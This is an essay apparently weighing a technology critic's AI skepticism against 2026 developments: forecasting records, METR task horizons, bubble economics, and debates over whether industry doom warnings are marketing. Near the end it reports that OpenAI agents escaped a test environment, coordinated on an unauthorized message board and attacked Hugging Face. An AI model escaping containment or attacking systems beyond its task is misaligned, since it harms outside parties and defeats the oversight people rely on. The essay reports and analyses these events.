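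In early 2025 Todd named four sources of AI progress: training on more data, training by trial and error, giving models longer to work on an answer, and building software that lets them act as agents. He expected all four to keep working through 2028, and so far they have. This doesn't fit very well with the idea that the research breakthrough Warzel asked for must have arrived, which would be one way to defend his wording.

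His scoring of forecasts is also a problem for Warzel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18. A reader who had followed Warzel's advice and treated their talk as marketing would have made worse predictions about the models than one who had believed them and allowed for some delay.

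His suspicion that impressive AI might still be only fairly useful has held up better. METR's time horizons come mostly from tasks that a computer can mark. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave real pieces of its work to six models, including the two that led its own capabilities index, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's.

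These gaps concern how well AI's ability on tests carries over to messy work, and don't show that the ability stopped growing. They may help explain why even Todd, who thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI, agrees that it hasn't yet had a large effect on GDP or employment. "Useful to many without being revolutionary" fairly describes AI's effect on the 2026 economic statistics, but not its results in mathematics that year.

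Several of the harms in the "good enough" scenario don't depend on AI having stopped improving. A student who lets a chatbot do the thinking loses something however good the chatbot is, and probably loses more if it is brilliant. But for the scenario to be the tragedy Warzel describes, society must also get too little in return, and he can no longer support that claim by arguing that AI has stopped improving.

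### Success, failure and the ground between them

In the crash article, Wong and Warzel argue that success might be as bad as failure. If the companies justify their investments, they will probably have built something that destroys countless jobs before people can adapt, and if they don't, there will be a financial disaster. Wong and Warzel conclude that ordinary people get "real, painful disruption" either way.

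This leaves out other possibilities, including the "good enough" scenario that Warzel had described ten weeks earlier. In that scenario, AI is useful but investors have overpaid for it, which could lead to a panic or to years of weak returns and canceled building projects. Another possibility is that AI becomes extremely capable but businesses take decades to reorganize around it, as they did with electricity. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defend a similar view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They warn, without mentioning Warzel, that anyone drawn to their view by disappointment with GPT-5 may have misunderstood it. Their argument is about how slowly societies absorb a technology, so it doesn't depend on AI progress stalling.

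AI could also work well and still lose investors money, because a bubble depends on the price people pay as well as on whether the product works. An investor might spend $10 billion on a data center, expecting it to earn $3 billion a year after running costs for five years. If competitors then open their own and the price of computing falls until the center earns half as much, it brings in $7.5 billion over its life. The investor loses $2.5 billion, while customers get excellent AI for less money. Better technology can add to the investor's losses if new chips do the same work more cheaply and make the old ones hard to rent out.

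Altman, Jeff Bezos and Google's Sundar Pichai all acknowledged an AI bubble while remaining optimistic about the technology, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025). So the mathematics results refute one of the crash article's reasons for expecting a crash, but not the article as a whole.

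## Utopian and doom predictions as marketing

Altman talks down his own industry when he says that AI is in a bubble, but Warzel suspects that talk of catastrophe can make investors want a share of an AI company. He discussed this on his podcast in February 2026, after an essay by an AI executive frightened many people online.

### "Talking his book"

On February 10, 2026, Matt Shumer, the head of an AI company, posted a long essay on X titled "Something Big Is Happening." He compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic shutdowns, and wrote that he was no longer needed for the technical work of his job. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes his list of the fields that would be next, including law, medicine, accounting and customer service. He said the people building AI expected this within one to five years. By X's count, the post had more than 83 million views in six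 days.

Warzel discussed it with the programmer and entrepreneur Anil Dash in Galaxy Brain's *The AI-Panic Cycle* (2026). He said that Shumer was probably "talking his book," a trader's phrase for promoting what one already owns, and that portraying the industry's products as so important that they are dangerous is "just good marketing."

The marketing explanation fits Shumer's essay because readers who are frightened by it will probably start using AI before their colleagues do, much as people who saw the pandemic coming bought supplies. It fits less well when a warning ends with a demand to stop building AI.

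Warzel applied this criticism fairly widely, though. He brought up a safety researcher who had just left Anthropic with a letter saying the world was in peril, and the podcast tour of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and asked, "are these guys afraid of their own shadow?" It struck him as nonsensical that they had set out to build a transformative machine and then panicked when it started to work. Dash replied that the industry's leaders live in a sealed bubble and compete for attention, and that repetition makes their predictions seem inevitable. He also thought some of the excitement was sincere, especially among people living through their first boom.

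But being alarmed by success is strange only if you expected success to be safe. *Superintelligence* (2016), an Idle Words talk that is otherwise skeptical of AI doom, recounts how physicists preparing to test the atomic bomb in 1945 calculated whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. The physicists were trying to build a bomb that worked, and they had no commercial reason to raise the danger.

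### Coding agents and fears about jobs

The panic followed the spread of coding agents, AI systems that carry out a series of computer tasks by themselves instead of answering one message at a time. Warzel called them the first paradigm shift in AI since chatbots. He said an agent told to clean out an inbox, pay a credit card bill or book a flight to Fiji would often do the job quite well. He had used Anthropic's Claude Code to update his blog, and he liked telling a computer to do computer things instead of asking a language model to imitate a therapist.

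In August 2025 Warzel had already granted that chatbots helped with coding, but he had seen little evidence that the models would evolve without a research breakthrough. Six months later he said that the hype was sometimes absurd and that "the change in the technology is also real." He presented this as news about the tools rather than as a change of mind, but it is a considerable revision. It also helps his argument about marketing, which no longer depends on the product being disappointing, since people exaggerate the merits of good products too.

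Warzel conceded that Shumer had tapped into real fears that don't depend on believing in AGI, since an employer chasing productivity might adopt the tools shortsightedly and hurt workers. Dash argued that companies sell AI to managers with the implied threat that staff must become ten times more efficient or lose their jobs. He also said that programmers and artists disagree so bitterly because AI takes the drudgery away from programmers and leaves them the creative part, while writers and illustrators feel that it does the reverse.

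Cory Doctorow, the writer and technology critic who was Warzel's guest in June, asks in his latest book who a technology works for and who it is used against. Quillette's *The Modern Mythology of AI* (2026) builds on this to argue that workers can lose their jobs to a tool that can't do the work, as long as their bosses believe it can. If that is right, predictions like Shumer's could help cause layoffs even if they are wrong about the technology.

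Warzel's own fears had not changed since the crash article. In May, he told the television host Chris Hayes in *Chris Hayes on Calibrating Your AI Anxiety* (2026) that he was scared of the job losses that would probably follow if AI earned investors the return they expected. He didn't lie awake over the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys humanity in the process.

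Warzel was less worried about machines matching the human mind. He took comfort in the idea that no amount of training data can supply the experience of having a body, such as getting sunburned or seeing a baby cry. Hayes wasn't sure this limit was permanent, since someone could put a model in a robot with sensors. Hayes also said that AI skeptics keep moving the goalposts, an accusation Warzel had made against the industry in 2024.

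### Profit, sincerity and truth

Warzel said only that Shumer benefits from his warning. It doesn't follow that Shumer disbelieves the warning or that it is false. A locksmith who warns of burglaries will sell more locks if people listen, but he may still be worried about burglars, and the burglaries may have happened.

The benefit makes Shumer's word weaker evidence. If he would have written the same essay whether or not jobs were in danger, the essay isn't evidence either way, so it gives readers no reason to feel safer. To judge the danger, they would have to look at what coding agents can do and what employers are doing with them.

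Warzel has something to gain from worry too, since he hosts a podcast about technology that makes people anxious, but that doesn't prove his own worry is fake. He told Hayes that "we all have AI psychosis," meaning that the subject was driving everyone a little mad, including the skeptics.

He also seems to accept that many people in the industry are sincere. In Galaxy Brain's *What Do the People Building AI Believe?* (2026), he described hype that could feel delusional alongside an "almost religious devotion" among people who think they are building God. In New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, another critic pointed out that warning of an AI apocalypse kept Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried in the press, but added that they might have believed their own warnings.

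Even the claim that predicting doom is profitable is only partly right, because the effect depends on the audience. In *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?* (Deep Questions with Cal Newport, 2026), the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport discussed the argument that investors who believe one company will end up doing all the world's work will want to own that company. He thought this was partly true, and gave the example of Anthropic's alarming presentation of its Mythos model, after which the company's valuation reached a trillion dollars. It is hard to tell how much the alarm contributed, because a model that could threaten the world's computer security would have made Anthropic more valuable even if the company had announced it calmly.

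Frightening talk seems to hurt AI companies with customers. Newport imagined the head of Pfizer promoting a psoriasis pill while worrying aloud that it would turn much of the population into zombies. Unlike the locksmith, who sells protection from the danger he describes, an AI company sells the source of the danger. Warzel cited an NBC News poll in which 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively. Hayes thought people were being rational, given that the billionaires building AI keep saying it will put millions out of work.

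Predictions of doom don't seem to be reliably good for business, since not all investors have welcomed them. Jasmine Sun, who writes about Silicon Valley's culture and was Warzel's guest in the episode about belief, said that venture capitalists objected when people who worried about extinction gained influence and called for regulation. The opposing camp, the accelerationists, used "doomer" as an insult.

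Newport's own explanation is cultural. In the 2000s a movement called rationalism grew online and around San Francisco, and some of its members studied threats to human survival. They multiplied the probability of each disaster by the harm it would do. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people counts as eight million expected deaths, so even an unlikely catastrophe deserves attention. In Newport's account, OpenAI and Anthropic came out of this community and its existing fears. He thinks their leaders "just kept talking the way that every single person they knew was talking."

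Warzel also thought the companies were starting to drop the doom talk because, ahead of their stock market listings, bankers had told them how it sounded. Altman had just written that "jobs doomerism is likely long-term wrong." Four months later the doom talk was louder than ever, much of it from Anthropic's staff.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon quit in early September after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." He rejected the marketing explanation in posts quoted by The Washington Times (2026), writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose milder words for the press. If he is right, the companies have been playing the danger down. This is one man's account of private conversations, but two colleagues who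 stayed at Anthropic supported much of what he said in public.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI act as people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees worry more. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear less responsible competitors. This answers Warzel's question from February fairly well, since these people are frightened of what they are making but continue because they expect someone worse to make it otherwise.

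Many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The timing fits the marketing explanation, since Anthropic was weeks away from a listing that could value it at $2 trillion. But the post's content fits it much less well, because a company that wanted to impress investors would hardly choose to tell them that it doesn't know how to control its future product.

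Coxon's resignation makes it less likely that he was insincere, though it can't show that he was right. Before him, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products." Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Coxon's more than 100 million. He thinks anger about data centers had made the audience receptive. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. He notes that this can happen to a true warning as easily as to a false one.

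In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls AI doom a story that the industry itself has imposed. But the idea is much older than the industry. In a 1951 lecture quoted in Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020), the computing pioneer Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers." The idea also has supporters outside the leading companies. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2022, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, according to Nolan. Ball has a better case if he means that the companies made an old idea famous.

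The warnings have also hurt the companies politically. Senator Ted Cruz, who usually argues for beating China in the AI race, called the risks frightening and said guardrails were needed, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. Axios also reported that Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch, and that Senator Chris Murphy said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first."

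Big companies may like safety paperwork because it burdens their smaller rivals more, but a ban on superintelligence would hurt the leading companies most. The harm that warnings about AI do to the companies doesn't prove that none of the warnings were marketing, since advertising can backfire. But it makes it harder to believe that the companies would still choose fear as a strategy.

### Are the warnings true?

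Newport was furious with Coxon's colleagues. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that they are sincere but mistaken about extinction, a combination people tend to miss when they explain such predictions as marketing.

In Newport's account, an agent is an ordinary computer program that sends a language model the goal and the current situation, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step, and repeats the process. Newport says this is mostly harmless in everyday coding, where the program blocks a long list of dangerous commands. Problems arise when developers give an agent hacking tools, remove the model's guardrails and let it run for days without supervision. He thinks the companies could stop building that kind of agent and lose almost no revenue. He doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent,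 because the models' abilities are too uneven and limited.

The argument about dangerous agents is persuasive, but the one about revenue is doubtful, because customers pay for agents largely so that they can work for a long time without supervision. Newport's view of the models' limits is also weaker than it would have been a year earlier, because the models have improved so quickly on measured tasks. Their uneven ability doesn't offer much protection either if a model is good at hacking.

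In August 2025, the same month as Warzel's essay on the "good enough" scenario, Matteo Wong reported in The Atlantic that the doomers were becoming harder to dismiss. In February 2026, Sun told Warzel that progress was more gradual than the doomers had predicted, and that "ChatGPT is not escaping its cage." Wong's case grew stronger that summer, when OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and the research group Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an unauthorized message board, and that roughly 700 of them eventually took part in the attack.

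The agents had coordinated and broken into a real company without anyone asking them to, which is one of the things safety researchers had been warning about. This is far from extinction, and nobody has shown that the agents had any goal beyond completing their assigned tasks, but some experts who had been relatively calm became more worried. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, had long expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to make it safe. In September he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of it very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He also has a stake, since he announced at the same time that he was taking a safety role at OpenAI, but his change of mind is still better evidence than another warning from someone who has always been afraid.

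Warzel's emphasis also changed. He and Wong opened a later Atlantic article, "The Singularity Is Not What It Seems," with the Hugging Face attack. The singularity is the hypothetical point when AI improves beyond human control. They blamed the people who had set the incentives and built inadequate safeguards, and ended with the line "It's not God in the machine; it's us."
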